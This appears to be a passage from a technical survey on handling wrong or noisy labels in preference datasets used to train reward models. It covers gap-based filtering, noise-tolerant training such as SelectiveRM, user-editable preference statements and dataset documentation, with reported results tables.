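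The approach needs skilled annotators at the start and a lot of computation afterwards. A bias in the small set of verified labels can affect decisions about millions of pairs. A filter of this kind is also likely to discard correct labels that the models would not predict, such as a minority preference or a choice that depended on specialist knowledge.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, use a filter that needs far fewer resources. They train a reward model on the whole dataset, use it to score both answers in every pair, and discard the pairs with the smallest gaps. They point out that most pairs have only one label, which makes a preference shared by 55% of people look unanimous. This distortion is smaller when people do agree. Collecting more labels would solve the problem, but estimating an even split to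 within ten points would take 97 labels for one pair.

GPT-4 judged 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each to check whether small gaps indicate doubtful labels. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, more than half received unanimous verdicts, and GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time. Among the 20% with the smallest gaps, fewer than 40% received unanimous verdicts, and GPT-4 agreed with the label less than 50% of the time.

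Lin and colleagues report that both reward models and tuned models were better after filtering, with three base models of different ability. One of their measures, "calibrated accuracy", is estimated from the reward model's own score gaps, so it can rise simply because the model has become more confident.

The filter also ignores the direction of the gap. If a pair is mislabelled and the reward model scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one, the pair stays in the dataset and strongly affects the scores in training. The filter removes pairs with similar scores, including comparisons between two good answers, which a reward model needs more of as its policy improves.

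### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Noise-tolerant training leaves the dataset unchanged and changes how the reward model learns from it. The simplest version builds the error rate into the loss. If a fault reverses 25% of labels and 70% of the recorded labels favour answer A, the true share favouring A is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.50, or 90%. A reward model trained with this correction would learn the correct score gap of 2.20 instead of 0.85.

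The correction depends on knowing the error rate. If the developer assumes 20%, the estimated share is 83% and the gap between the scores is 1.61. At 30%, the estimated share rises to 100%, and training would push the scores apart without limit. A single rate also can't describe errors that cluster on difficult prompts.

Pan and colleagues developed SelectiveRM for ratings of single answers, to handle errors that vary from one answer to another. At each step, it matches labelled answers with the reward model's predictions, and a match gets a higher penalty if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the predicted score. An answer marked bad among many similar answers marked good therefore gets a high penalty. SelectiveRM has to match only a set share of the answers, so it leaves out those with the highest penalties and learns from the others.

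The researchers reversed labels in three datasets and compared SelectiveRM with 15 other methods on unaltered test labels. The table shows the share of variation in the test labels that the reward models explained. F-correction is a version of the simple method, and ILDE performed best among the 15 other methods.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
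| F-correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

The benefit shrank when Pan and colleagues used the reward models to tune chatbots. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM raised a Qwen model's safety score on one benchmark from 0.727 to 0.745 and a Llama 2 model's from 0.953 to 0.965.

SelectiveRM works best when the share of answers it keeps is about one minus the error rate, but real datasets don't come with a known error rate. For HH-RLHF, the Cleanlab estimate of 39% would mean keeping 61% of the data, while the AI judge's estimate of 15% would mean keeping 85%. Matching also takes more computation than ordinary training.

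Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM assumes wrong labels look inconsistent with the labels on similar examples. Labels that reflect a bias shared by most annotators don't look inconsistent. If annotators usually reward jargon, the rare label that penalises it looks like the mistake, and SelectiveRM may drop it. It could also drop a careful annotator's low rating for a fluent answer with one false date, because the answer resembles many good ones.

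### Letting people correct the model in words

Annotators usually know something about why they chose an answer, which an ordinary label doesn't record. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct what a preference model has inferred about them. A language model writes reasons for choosing each of two options, then condenses those from many pairs into a short list of dimensions. For films, these included emotional depth and humour. After each choice, the person sees up to three statements about their apparent tastes and can edit them.

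The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each of whom made 20 choices. Limiting the preference model to ten named dimensions made it 8.1 percentage points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 on films than limiting it to ten random ones. The table shows the further change from people's edits.

| How people edited the statements | Moral dilemmas | Films |
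|---|---|---|
| Kept or removed each one | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Moved each one along a five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The −0.7 difference in accuracy on films was not statistically significant, so keeping or removing statements had no measurable effect. Participants still preferred the summaries of their tastes that used those edits. People can evidently prefer a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better, so a developer should test edits on new choices before trusting them.

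There is less evidence for chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues produced 15 dimensions for them, including conciseness, structure and clarity, but did not test these with people. The dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for the dilemmas and films. A reward model limited to these dimensions would lose all other distinctions between answers. In their experiments, Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted one small model to each person and did not train a language model.

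Movva and colleagues tried a narrower correction on the Community Alignment dataset. Its annotators generally disliked prose where a list was possible, but an estimated 18% preferred it. Adjusting only this feature for each person, using up to 16 conversations, improved predictions by about 1%. This gain is small, but the adjustment left political and moral features unchanged, so a user could get paragraphs without also getting answers tailored to their politics.

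### Documentation

Many of these repairs depend on records that only the dataset's makers can keep. Movva and colleagues could identify the 18% because Community Alignment labels each choice with an anonymous annotator number. UltraFeedback's maintainers could correct their scores because they had kept GPT-4's critiques and separate ratings. If they had published only the chosen and rejected answers, the fault would have been much harder to find and could not have been corrected the same way.

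Useful documentation for a preference dataset would include the source of the prompts, the models that wrote the answers, who or what chose between the answers, and the instructions for choosing. It would also list known faults and later changes. Writing this down takes little effort while the work is under way, though annotators' details may need protection, and a company may not want to reveal its suppliers or methods.

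Missing or overlooked records lead to mistakes. Bharadwaj and colleagues mistook the Skywork collection's machine-made labels for human choices. A developer who did the same might try to correct the preference for lists by retraining annotators who had never seen the pairs.

Documentation can't delete a valid preference, but it can't prevent misuse either. Warnings are easy to ignore, and they get lost when developers merge datasets. Unless each pair in a merged file keeps a record of its source, a developer can't tell whether it came from LMArena or HH-RLHF, or which annotators preferred the refusal.
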